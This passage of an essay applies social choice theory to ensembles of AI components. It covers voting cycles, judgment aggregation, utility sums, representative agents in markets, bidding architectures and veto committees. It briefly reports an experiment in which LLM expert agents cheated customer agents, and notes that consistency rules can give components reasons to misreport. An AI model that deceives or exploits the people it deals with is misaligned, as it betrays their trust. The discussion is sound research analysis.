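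Liu and colleagues were thinking about how language models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and a *reward model* learns to score responses in line with those comparisons. When there are no ties, scores can match all of the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. A reward model's scores always produce a coherent ranking, so when the majority's preferences do contain a cycle, the reward model must get at least one of them wrong.

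Liu and colleagues do not give values for the constants, so their bound doesn't show how many options it takes for cycles to become common. In simulations by Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, cycles appear among three random voters in 32 per cent of cases with five options and in 86 per cent with nine.

Gordienko and colleagues also looked for cycles in real data, using results for 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Each metric, such as accuracy, speed or output length, counts as a voter that ranks the models by score. On the formal logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The researchers found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

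That figure shows that cycles exist but doesn't measure how frequent they are. A subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models. With 23 models, each subject has up to 35,420 such combinations, so the six subjects with no cycle are perhaps more surprising than the ones with cycles. The voters are metrics, which have no goals and cannot look ahead, so the study is evidence about how people combine evaluations and only indirectly about groups of AI systems.

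A second analysis gives a better idea of frequency. Gordienko and colleagues fixed 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics in advance and tested every combination on every subject, which made 198,702 cases. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 93.7 per cent of them, compared with 66.6 per cent for random rankings. With three metrics voting, cycles appeared this often:

| Models compared | Random rankings | MMLU results |
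|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 6.0% |
| 9 | 85.8% | 20.0% |

Real rankings cycle less mainly because the voters agree more. Four of the six metrics in this analysis are slightly different measures of accuracy. When all three voters were accuracy metrics, majority voting almost always gave a consistent ranking. With one accuracy metric and two measures of efficiency, it failed in 19 per cent of cases. The overall figure of 93.7 per cent therefore partly reflects near-duplicate voters, and components with conflicting aims would do worse. When seven classifiers were ranked by accuracy, training time and prediction time on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 40 datasets gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one classifier still beat all the others, so the cycle would not have prevented choosing the best one.

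A slight shared preference among voters also protects large groups from cycles. The figure of 8.8 per cent assumes that every contest is a toss-up. If three options instead have weights of 3, 2 and 1 in the model of Liu and colleagues, a voter prefers the first to the second with probability 3/5, the second to the third with probability 2/3, and the first to the third with probability 3/4. With enough voters, the majorities will almost certainly follow the weights and form a ranking. This is compatible with the bound of Liu and colleagues, which holds the number of voters fixed as the number of options grows. A small ensemble choosing among many options is therefore most at risk of cycles. AI models with similar training may share preferences, but they may then share errors too.

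### Votes on connected claims

Majority votes can also contradict each other when the voters aren't ranking options. Suppose three AI reviewers vote on whether a program works (p), whether it is secure (q), and whether both are true ("p and q"), which is the condition for releasing it.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
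| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the panel accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The panel releases the program if it votes on p and q separately and draws the conclusion from those results, but blocks it if it votes on the conclusion directly.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of individual judgments, give every member the same influence, and reach the same verdict on any two propositions with the same pattern of support. No such rule always produces complete and consistent judgments on p, q and "p and q".

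The table is enough to prove this for three reviewers. The verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many reviewers accept it. Suppose two votes are enough. The panel then accepts p and accepts q, so consistency requires it to accept "p and q", which has one vote. One vote must then be enough for any proposition, including "not p", so the panel accepts both p and its opposite. If two votes are not enough, the panel rejects p and must accept "not p", which has one vote. One vote is then also enough for "p and q", so the panel accepts "p and q" while rejecting p.

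*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends this work to numerical estimates. In its example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, and each expert's total equals the product of the other two figures. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a total output of €2,900 billion. These medians are inconsistent, because €106,000 times 26 million is only €2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates can produce the same inconsistency.

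They also prove that groups face a choice between consistency and honesty. Members can pull an average towards their own view by exaggerating it, but under the median rule they gain no such influence by misreporting. But when three or more issues are connected, no rule can be both consistent and safe from manipulation if it also accepts all consistent inputs, treats members equally and is neutral between rival sets of judgments. A designer who removes an ensemble's contradictions may therefore give its components a reason to misreport.

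The median rule performs better when the members are good judges. Dietrich and List assume that members judge independently and that, on every issue, each has a better-than-even chance of not overestimating the true value and a better-than-even chance of not underestimating it. They show that under these assumptions, which they call very unrealistic, the median's chance of being correct rises towards one as the group grows. The chance of a contradiction falls towards zero, because the truth is consistent. If the members only tend to be competent, because the evidence sometimes misleads them all, the median's chance of being correct still rises with group size but levels off below one.

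Another remedy is to vote only on certain premises and deduce everything else. This always gives consistent judgments, but the result depends on the choice of premises. For the software panel the choice is fairly natural, since whether to release the program depends on the other two questions. Dietrich and List doubt that there is a clear way to choose premises about an economy or a climate, where every variable affects the others.

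### Preferences along a single line

Each way of avoiding cycles gives up one of Arrow's conditions. One can give up unrestricted domain by allowing only *single-peaked* preferences, where the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of voters then always gives a consistent ranking, and the middle voter's favourite wins, as in the simulated countries of the previous section.

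With three options, preferences are single-peaked if at least one option is nobody's last choice, because that option can stand in the middle. The preferences in Condorcet's example fail this test because each plan is some reviewer's last choice. Three random voters pass it 78 per cent of the time, and only a quarter of the remaining cases contain a cycle, so single-peaked preferences are sufficient but not necessary to avoid one. Gordienko and colleagues found single-peaked rankings in 93 per cent of their comparisons of three models but in only 23 per cent of those with nine, although majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 80 per cent of the nine-model comparisons.

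An ensemble deciding how cautious a system should be, from very lax to very strict, might well have single-peaked preferences. If its members weigh caution against cost and speed, the options no longer fall along a single line. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when options vary along two or more dimensions, someone who controls the agenda can usually steer majority votes from any option to any other.

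### Scores and lotteries

Arrow's independence condition is the other one that researchers commonly weaken. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, regard weakening it as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. Leaving some pairs of options unranked instead tends to give some components a veto.

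The best-known rule of this kind is the *Borda count*. With three options, each voter gives two points to its favourite, one to the next and none to the last. The totals always form a ranking, possibly with ties, and Condorcet's three plans tie with three points each. But the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose three reviewers rank the plans A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B gets seven points, A six and C two, so B wins. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. C's presence therefore decides whether A or B wins, even though all five reviewers rank C below B.

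Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect on MMLU. They ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank across three metrics, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one such addition reversed the order of two of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus.

The Borda count removes cycles from each decision but allows reversals between decisions. For example, a system might pick A when the options are A and B, but pick B when C is also available. Such a system has no single stable ranking. A designer could prevent these reversals by always scoring the same fixed list of options, including unavailable ones. The ensemble would then be coherent, but whoever chose the options on the list would have influenced its goal.

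What a group appears to want depends on the voting rule as well as on the voters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle, and three respectable rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda count ranks the options C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle at its narrowest majority, ranks them B, C, A.

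A panel can also choose by lottery. Imagine two players who each pick an option and score by how large a majority prefers theirs to the other player's. There is always a lottery over the options that no other strategy beats on average. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses lotteries of this kind to identify the best AI agents for a given task. For the cycling panel, the lottery gives each plan a one-in-three chance, which favours nobody but does not make the panel coherent. A system with a utility function would randomise only among plans of equal utility, but this panel would choose A over B with certainty if they were the only two.

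### Adding up utilities

Rankings leave out how strongly each component prefers one option to another. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that groups can be coherent if they use this information. Suppose every component maximises expected utility, the composite does too, and the composite is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its components are. Harsanyi proved that the composite's utility must be a weighted sum of the components' utilities, plus a constant.

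If two lotteries give every component the same expected utility, the composite has to count them as equal, so its expected utility can depend only on the components' expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each component the average of its two expected utilities, and must do the same for the composite. The same reasoning applies to mixtures in any other proportion. The only formula that meets these conditions is a weighted sum of the components' expected utilities plus a constant.

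Suppose that the three reviewers have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reviewer 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The reviewers' rankings have not changed, but the sums rank C first, then B, then A, with no cycle. B now ranks above A, even though two reviewers prefer A, because reviewer 2 loses more from choosing A over B than the other two gain combined.

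The weights are hard to choose because a utility function has no natural scale. Multiplying all of reviewer 1's utilities by ten would not change any of its choices, but the sums would become 10.2, 5 and 1.9, and A would win. The reviewers' behaviour doesn't show which scale is right, so someone has to choose it, and that choice partly determines the composite's goal. A reviewer that reports its own utilities also has a reason to exaggerate them.

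Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the components agree on the probabilities. Suppose two agents care only about tokens, and a dealer offers them a contract on whether a software release will succeed. If it succeeds, agent 1 receives one token and agent 2 pays two. If it fails, agent 1 pays two and agent 2 receives one. Agent 1 thinks success is 90 per cent likely, so it expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 tokens. Agent 2 thinks failure is 90 per cent likely and also expects to gain 0.7. Both want to sign, but if they do, together they will lose one token to the dealer whether the release succeeds or fails.

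A composite that gives the two agents equal weight must therefore refuse a contract that both of them want, whatever probability it assigns to success. If it always respected their unanimous wishes, it would accept a certain loss. Changing the weights can fix a single example, but not the general problem. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if components differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, a composite that maximises expected utility can respect all their unanimous preferences only by adopting one component's beliefs and goals. That component is much like Arrow's dictator, even though the composite now has information about the strength of each component's preferences.

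In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a solution that requires the composite to respect unanimity only when its components agree on the relevant probabilities. The composite can then use a weighted average of their beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities, and is fully coherent. In the example, it would turn down the dealer's contract, although each agent would sign it if deciding alone.

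## Markets of rational traders

A market combines its traders' choices by adding up their purchases. Each trader spends its own money on the goods it likes best at current prices. The market has a utility function if a single imagined chooser, given all the traders' money and facing the same prices, would always buy exactly what the traders buy in total. This chooser is the market's representative agent. A market may not have one even if every trader is perfectly consistent, though many economic models assume it does.

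### Consistent traders with inconsistent totals

Suppose two traders have 4 units of money each and can buy two goods. The goods cost 2 and 1 on Monday, and 1 and 2 on Tuesday. Each trader spends all its money on both days:

| | Monday, prices (2, 1) | Tuesday, prices (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Trader 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 2) |
| Total | (3.2, 1.6) | (1.6, 3.2) |

On Tuesday, trader 1 could have bought its Monday bundle for only 2, so it evidently prefers the Tuesday bundle. The Tuesday bundle would have cost 4.4 on Monday, more than trader 1 had, so its Monday purchase doesn't contradict this preference. Trader 2 prefers its Monday bundle, which it could not have afforded on Tuesday, so its choices are consistent too.

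The traders together spend 8 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, but each day's total would have cost only 6.4 at the other day's prices. A single chooser who likes having more of both goods could not have made both purchases, because they would have to prefer each total to the other.

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) gives the general test, the *Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference*. A purchase shows that the buyer likes the chosen bundle at least as much as any other bundle it could have afforded, and these comparisons can link into chains. A buyer fails the test if a chain ranks X at least as high as Y, but the buyer once chose Y when X was strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases passes if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits it. Each trader's purchases pass the test, but their combined purchases fail it.

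*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an index that measures how consistent a set of purchases is. The index is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when we compare each purchase only with bundles that cost at most e times what the buyer spent. Each trader's purchases score 1, but their combined purchases score 6.4/8 = 0.8.

The example depends on each trader buying more of one good on the day that good is more expensive, which is unusual. A consistent buyer can do this, as when a poor household buys more rice after its price rises because it can no longer afford meat. If traders' money is fixed, two totals can contradict each other only if at least one trader shifts its spending this way. Contradictions arise more easily when prices also affect how much money the traders have.

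### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem

In many markets, traders arrive with goods and get their money by selling them, so a rise in a good's price makes its owners richer. A trader's *excess demand* is the amount of each good it wants to hold minus the amount it already owns. The sum of the traders' excess demands is a function Z(p) of the prices p, and the market is in equilibrium when Z(p) is zero. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out what shapes this function can take.

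*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) lists three properties that total excess demand, Z(p), inherits from rational traders. It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump. It satisfies Walras' law, p·Z(p) = 0, because traders pay for everything they buy with what they sell. It satisfies Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ, because doubling every price doubles both costs and incomes.

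Debreu proved that total excess demand need not have any other property. For any function that meets these three conditions and any positive number ε, however small, there is a group of traders whose total excess demand is exactly that function whenever all prices are above ε. Each trader has textbook preferences and starts with some of every good, and the group needs only as many traders as there are goods.

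A market of rational traders can therefore have several equilibria. *Market Excess Demand Functions* (Sonnenschein, 1972) had already shown that the excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial over some range of prices. A cubic, for example, can cross zero three times, so that supply equals demand at three different prices. If the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer and falls when they want less, it can settle at the lowest or the highest of the three, depending on where it starts.

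Like McGarvey's result about majorities, the theorem is proved by choosing individuals to fit the pattern. It does not imply that strange patterns are common. It also does not imply that the market is wasteful, because under the standard assumptions no one in a competitive equilibrium can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

The result is also limited to prices above ε, and *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) shows that it does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices. The economist Yves Balasko argued in 1986 that behaviour near zero prices rules out many of the functions, though Kirman thought the basic point still held.

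The theorem also concerns an observer who sees only prices and totals. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that data on prices and each trader's income can contradict the assumption that all the traders are rational. Much of the apparent freedom of total demand therefore comes from not observing how income is distributed among the traders.

### When a representative agent exists

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman asked when a market has the same representative no matter how money is divided among the traders. For this to hold, moving one unit of money from one trader to another must leave total purchases unchanged, so every trader, rich or poor, must spend an extra unit in the same way. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that essentially only two kinds of market meet this condition. In one, the traders have identical *homothetic* preferences,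 meaning that a trader with twice the money buys twice as much of everything. In the other, they have *quasi-linear* preferences, meaning that one good, usually money itself, adds to utility at a constant rate, so any extra wealth goes into that good alone.

Edmund Eisenberg found a weaker condition in 1961. Traders can have different homothetic preferences if each one's share of the total money stays fixed. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2023), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, give a short derivation. Let Eᵢ(p) be the least money that buys trader i one unit of utility at prices p. A homothetic trader with money bᵢ demands bᵢ∇ln Eᵢ(p), where ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to each price. If the traders have B units of money in total, their purchases add up to

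Σᵢ bᵢ∇ln Eᵢ(p) = B∇ln E(p), where ln E(p) = Σᵢ (bᵢ/B) ln Eᵢ(p).

The right-hand side is the demand of a single homothetic chooser with money B. Up to a constant, the logarithm of this chooser's utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the traders' utilities. Each trader's weight is their share of the money, whereas Harsanyi's theorem left the weights for someone to choose. The scale of each trader's utility also no longer matters, because multiplying a utility by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm.

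Eisenberg's condition rules out the two traders in the table. On Tuesday, trader 1 could have bought 4 units of good 1 but chose (1.6, 1.2). If its preferences were homothetic, dividing both options by 1.1 would not change their ranking, so it would like 1.45 units of good 1 and 1.09 of good 2 at least as much as 3.64 units of good 1. On Monday it could have bought that smaller mix for 4 but chose 2 units of good 1, so it would have to like 2 units of good 1 at least as much as 3.64.

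When traders bring goods to the market instead of fixed shares of money, every price change also shifts wealth between them. Mantel showed in 1976 that, as a result, total demand is as unrestricted as before, even if traders have homothetic preferences.

Jackson and Yariv set a stricter standard by requiring the representative to belong to the same family of choosers as the traders. Suppose a group shares a reward x, and member i's utility is (x^(1−aᵢ) − 1)/(1 − aᵢ). The number aᵢ measures the member's risk aversion, which is the same for rewards of every size. If two equally weighted members have a = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the sum of their utilities has a risk aversion of 0.5 when x is 1 but only 0.24 when x is 100, so no single value of a describes the pair. Differing discount rates, which measure impatience, cause a similar problem.

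Jackson and Yariv prove that when each trader consumes its own goods, a representative agent exists only if utility is linear in those goods. For example, if two traders each have utility √x and split 4 units equally, their average utility is 1.41. If one trader gets all 4 units, the average is 1. A representative agent whose utility depends only on the total would value both allocations equally.

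These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The sum is still a utility function for the pair sharing a reward, though it belongs to a different family. The result on private goods requires a match for every possible division of the goods, including divisions that no market would produce. Jackson and Yariv have a strong case against modellers who give an economy one person's risk aversion, but their theorems do not show that such groups are incoherent.

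### Wealth as a hidden variable

Under Eisenberg's condition, the representative changes whenever the traders' shares of wealth change. Suppose both goods cost 1, trader 1 always spends three quarters of its money on good 1, and trader 2 always spends a quarter of its money on good 1. With 4 units of money each, they buy (4, 4) in total. If they first bet 2 units on the weather and trader 1 wins, it has 6 units and trader 2 has 2, so they buy (5, 3) in total. If trader 2 wins, they buy (3, 5).

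Prices and total money are the same in all three cases, and neither trader's preferences have changed. An observer who sees only prices and totals would think the market's preferences had shifted for no reason, but could predict the totals exactly by also looking at each trader's wealth.

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* uses this hidden variable to argue that markets have no utility function in general, even though nobody can drain money from them. Traders never spontaneously give their wealth to one another, so the market, like the committee that needs unanimity, keeps whatever distribution of wealth it already has.

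The cycling panel of reviewers lost tokens because two reviewers could force a swap on the third, but a trade needs the consent of everyone in it. Each trader's own ranking has no cycle, so no series of trades that each trader accepts can leave any of them worse off by its own ranking. This holds even though the totals in the table look like those of a buyer whom a dealer could exploit.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* points out that a system can resist money pumps and still lack a utility function, because having one also requires not passing up free gains. *Why Not Subagents?* raises the possibility that contracts between the traders could capture such gains and so restore a single utility function.

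### Representatives that mislead

Kirman concluded that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". One of his complaints was that modellers can always invent an agent whose best purchase matches the market's at a single equilibrium. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) describes such an agent for traders who deal with a program that sets prices by a formula. The construction works for any number of traders with different preferences, but the agent's utility function generally changes with the equilibrium, so it has the same weakness as the utility function copied from a creature's twitches.

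Even a representative that matches the market's choices over a range of prices can fail when the rules change. Kirman cites Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe's model of new margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The requirements constrain only some investors, so the old representative no longer matches the market, and a forecast based on it is wrong.

A representative can also always match the traders' total demand and still rank situations differently than they do. Michael Jerison gave a numerical example in 1984 with two consumers who each receive a fixed share of total income. Both prefer situation A to situation B, but their representative prefers B.

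Comparing only the two purchases could not reveal this conflict. If each consumer prefers its bundle in A, that bundle must have been too expensive for it in B, so the representative could not have afforded the total from A in B either. Its ranking of B above A must therefore come from a chain of choices at other prices. The conflict also cannot arise under Eisenberg's condition, because a weighted sum of the consumers' log utilities always rises when every consumer's utility rises.

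Jerison's later paper *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* examines how large the conflict can be. In one example, a price doubles, and the consumers need 56 per cent more income than their representative to make up for it. Conflicts this large arise only when the representative buys more of a good as its price rises, which is rare. The example shows that a representative can match a group's choices without matching its interests, but Jerison judged that the conflicts are probably small in most macroeconomic models.

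### AI systems that allocate work by bidding

Some AI systems use an internal market to decide which component acts. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces the idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s and Eric Baum's later Hayek machine. At each step, the components bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, collects any reward and receives the next winner's bid. A component can therefore profit from making progress that others build on, even if it never completes a task itself.

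Under certain conditions, a market of rational traders pursues a single goal. In 2020, Michael Chang and colleagues analysed auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If each component cares only about its current transaction, its best bid is what the right to act is worth to it. If every component also has an exact copy, the two highest bids are equal, so the price equals the greatest total reward the system can expect from that point on. Each component then earns the most by passing on the most valuable situation it can. The policy that maximises the whole system's reward is therefore an equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one.

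Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that exact copies compete away all profit, so their owners would have no reason to take part. They also tested the opposite extreme, a simulated translation market with only one component for each pair of languages. A lone buyer can bid almost nothing, so the components that did the earlier steps could not cover their costs. They went bankrupt and the market collapsed. Each lone buyer was acting sensibly, so the fault lay in how the market joined the components.

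Competition between components with slightly different costs fixed this. The market then found the cheapest chain of translations, such as French to English through Spanish for $0.02 instead of directly for $0.50. In a market for answering questions from news and other sources, components built on a small Gemini model reached 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent for the same model alone. A larger model alone reached 79 per cent at about ten times the cost.

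The same news market fell to 40 per cent when the components learned to bid with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. As competition grew, PPO compared current profits with the higher profits of earlier rounds, which wrongly trained the components to bid less. The error was in the individual bidders, since the market's rules had not changed.

Gorman's conditions help explain when internal markets are coherent. A component whose only goal is money has quasi-linear preferences, so the distribution of wealth makes no difference as long as every component can afford to bid what a task is worth to it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's algorithm, however, caps each bid at the bidder's wealth, and training consists of letting each component's wealth change.

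The cap creates path dependence. In a small example, component X starts with 1 token and component Y with 2. Only X can do task a, which pays 3. Task b pays 5 if X does it and 4 if Y does. Each component bids what the task would earn it, or all its tokens if it has fewer. If task b comes first, Y outbids X by 2 to 1, and the system earns 4 + 3 = 7. If task a comes first, X wins it, ends up with 3 tokens and then outbids Y for task b, so the system earns 3 + 5 = 8.

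*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case of this on a larger scale. The components are prompts for a language model, each with a fixed bid. Wealthy components produce variants of themselves, and bankrupt ones are replaced. On a set of mathematics problems, a population trained from easy to hard reached about 57 per cent accuracy, while one trained in the reverse order reached about 47 per cent.

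This is weak evidence of path dependence, because 57 per cent was the best result in the easy-to-hard order and the average was only 43.9. The gap between the two orders is smaller than the gap between the best and average runs in one of them. A single model can also learn better from an easy-to-hard sequence, so the result does not isolate the effect of wealth. Qi and colleagues froze the population and stopped all payments during testing, so wealth was no longer a hidden variable that shifted from one test question to the next. The order of training may still affect which system emerges.

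*Diagon* (2026), a testbed in which AI agents post tasks and bid for them, records each agent's final wealth and how unequal the balances are. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks with different starting balances and compare what the market does.

### Markets of language model agents

Language models also trade as separate agents, and here it is easy to mistake individual failings for effects of aggregation. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a famous 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per round, and each knew only its own limit price. In theory, six trades should take place at $2.00. The fifth and last round went as follows, with efficiency meaning the share of the possible gains that the traders achieved:

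| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 0.91 |
| Humans (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |

These results came from how the agents bargained. GPT-5.4 agents, for example, often improved the best offer by one cent at a time and never closed the gap, so they missed profitable trades. Aggregation cannot explain the results, because each trader cared only about its profit on a single unit, which made preferences quasi-linear and gave the market one clear equilibrium price. Newer models may bargain better, but the smallest model did best, so general ability is not the only factor.

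In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played experts who diagnose and fix a problem, and customers who cannot tell which treatment they need. If customers can see which treatment they get, they should look for experts who earn the same profit on cheap and expensive treatments, because such experts have no reason to cheat. The customer agents focused mainly on low prices and were easy to exploit. This was a mistake, but the experts who cheated them were pursuing profit effectively. In single encounters, cheating almost disappeared when Erlei and Meub told the experts to care about fairness or total welfare.

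Agents can also depart from theory in ways that help the market. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable matching experiments. But procedures under which nobody can gain by lying did not always produce more honest reports than procedures without that guarantee. Theorems about rational traders therefore don't reliably predict how a market of language models will behave, even when the market works well.

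Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that individual agents' mistakes do not distort prices if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Agents built on the same model may well share a bias, which would not average out however many agents were added.

The consistency test from the two-trader example can separate the two sources of incoherence. *Revealed Rationality* suggests giving a model a role, a budget and a list of prices, then asking it to divide the budget among the goods. Researchers could test each agent in a market this way, then test the agents' combined purchases. If every agent passes but the combined purchases fail, aggregation is responsible. If some agents fail too, their own inconsistency may explain the result. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of such tests vary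 with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, so the individual tests should use the same prompts and roles as the market itself.

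## Vetoes and incomplete preferences

A trade in a market needs the consent of only the traders who make it. If every component of a composite has a veto, any change needs the consent of all the components. Such a composite cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as a majority can, but it often has no preference between two options.

Suppose two AI reviewers control which of three plans a system follows. The plans are X, a slightly improved version called X+, and a different plan, Y. The system switches plans only if both reviewers agree. Their utilities are:

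| | X+ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both reviewers prefer X+ to X, so the committee will replace X with X+ and never go back. Reviewer 1 vetoes any switch from X or X+ to Y, and reviewer 2 vetoes any switch from Y to X or X+. The committee therefore ranks X+ above X but does not rank Y against either, and its final plan depends on where it starts. If it starts with X, it can move to X+, but if it starts with Y, it keeps Y even when X+ is available.

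### Gaps and ties

The committee has a gap in its preferences between X and Y, like Kay's between the beach holiday and the painting course. This isn't a tie, because the committee refuses both to switch between X and Y and to give up Y for X+, which is slightly better than X. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes this comparison with a slightly better option as the small improvement test, the traditional way to detect a gap in preferences. No utility function can treat both of the committee's gaps as ties, because Y would need the same utility as both X and X+, although X+ must have a higher utility than X.

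Gaps and ties also lead to different behaviour. A system with a tie between two plans will switch for any bonus, however small. The committee will switch from X to Y only for a bonus worth more than 1 to reviewer 1, because reviewer 1 loses 1 by switching.

The small improvement test assumes that ties are transitive. Imagine a system that scores X at 0, Y at 1 and X+ at 2, and counts two plans as tied unless their scores differ by more than 1. It would prefer X+ to X but treat Y as tied with both, so it would fail the test without having any gaps in its preferences. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which such arguments show that preferences are incomplete. We know the committee's preferences are incomplete because we know the rule that produces its refusals.

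### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function describes the committee, but a set of them does. In a *multi-utility representation*, a system counts A as at least as good as B exactly when

u(A) ≥ u(B) for every utility function u in a set U.

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed that when a system's preferences are incomplete, a single utility function can still agree with all of them, but it will also rank pairs that the system does not. For the committee, such a function could put Y above X+, below X or between them. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can match the preferences exactly, provided that preferences between lotteries satisfy the usual axioms except completeness. The system then counts one lottery as at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under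 every function in the set. The committee's set contains the two functions in the table.

A committee with a gap between two outcomes can still have preferences about lotteries that involve them. Our committee refuses to replace X with Y, but it would replace X with a lottery that gives X+ with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. Reviewer 1 expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 from the lottery, compared with 2 from X. Reviewer 2 expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 1 from X.

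### A way around Arrow's theorem

A composite that may leave options unranked can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Pareto rule, which ranks A above B only if every member does. The rule works for every combination of rankings, respects unanimity and compares each pair separately. No member is a dictator, because any other member can block a ranking. The rule also produces no cycles, because when every member ranks A above B and B above C, every member also ranks A above C.

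The proof of Arrow's theorem relied on two facts about decisive groups. The members shared by any two decisive groups form a decisive group, and if we divide the ensemble into two parts, one of them is decisive. Only the second fact depends on completeness. If one part ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A, the ensemble's ranking must match one of them if it is complete and allows no ties, but an incomplete ranking can leave A and B unranked relative to each other. The first fact still holds without completeness, so the members who belong to every decisive group are decisive together, though there may be several of them instead of one.

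These members form an *oligarchy*, meaning the composite ranks A at least as high as B exactly when every one of them does. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) proves that with three or more options, an oligarchy is the only kind of rule for incomplete rankings that respects unanimity, judges each pair separately and ranks one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Allan Gibbard proved the first theorem of this kind in 1969, for rules whose strict preferences are transitive but whose ties need not be. John Weymark extended the result to incomplete rankings in 1984.

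Every oligarch has a veto, and the other members have no influence. In a panel of five reviewers with two oligarchs, the other three could all change their minds without affecting the result. A designer who wants to treat the members equally must therefore make all of them oligarchs, which gives the Pareto rule again.

The Pareto rule leaves more pairs unranked as the panel grows. If n members rank the options at random, they all agree on a given pair with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This probability is 1/2 for two members, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Models with similar training would agree more often, and models with opposed goals less often. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, consider universal vetoes reasonable for some small committees but impractical where conflicts are bound to arise.

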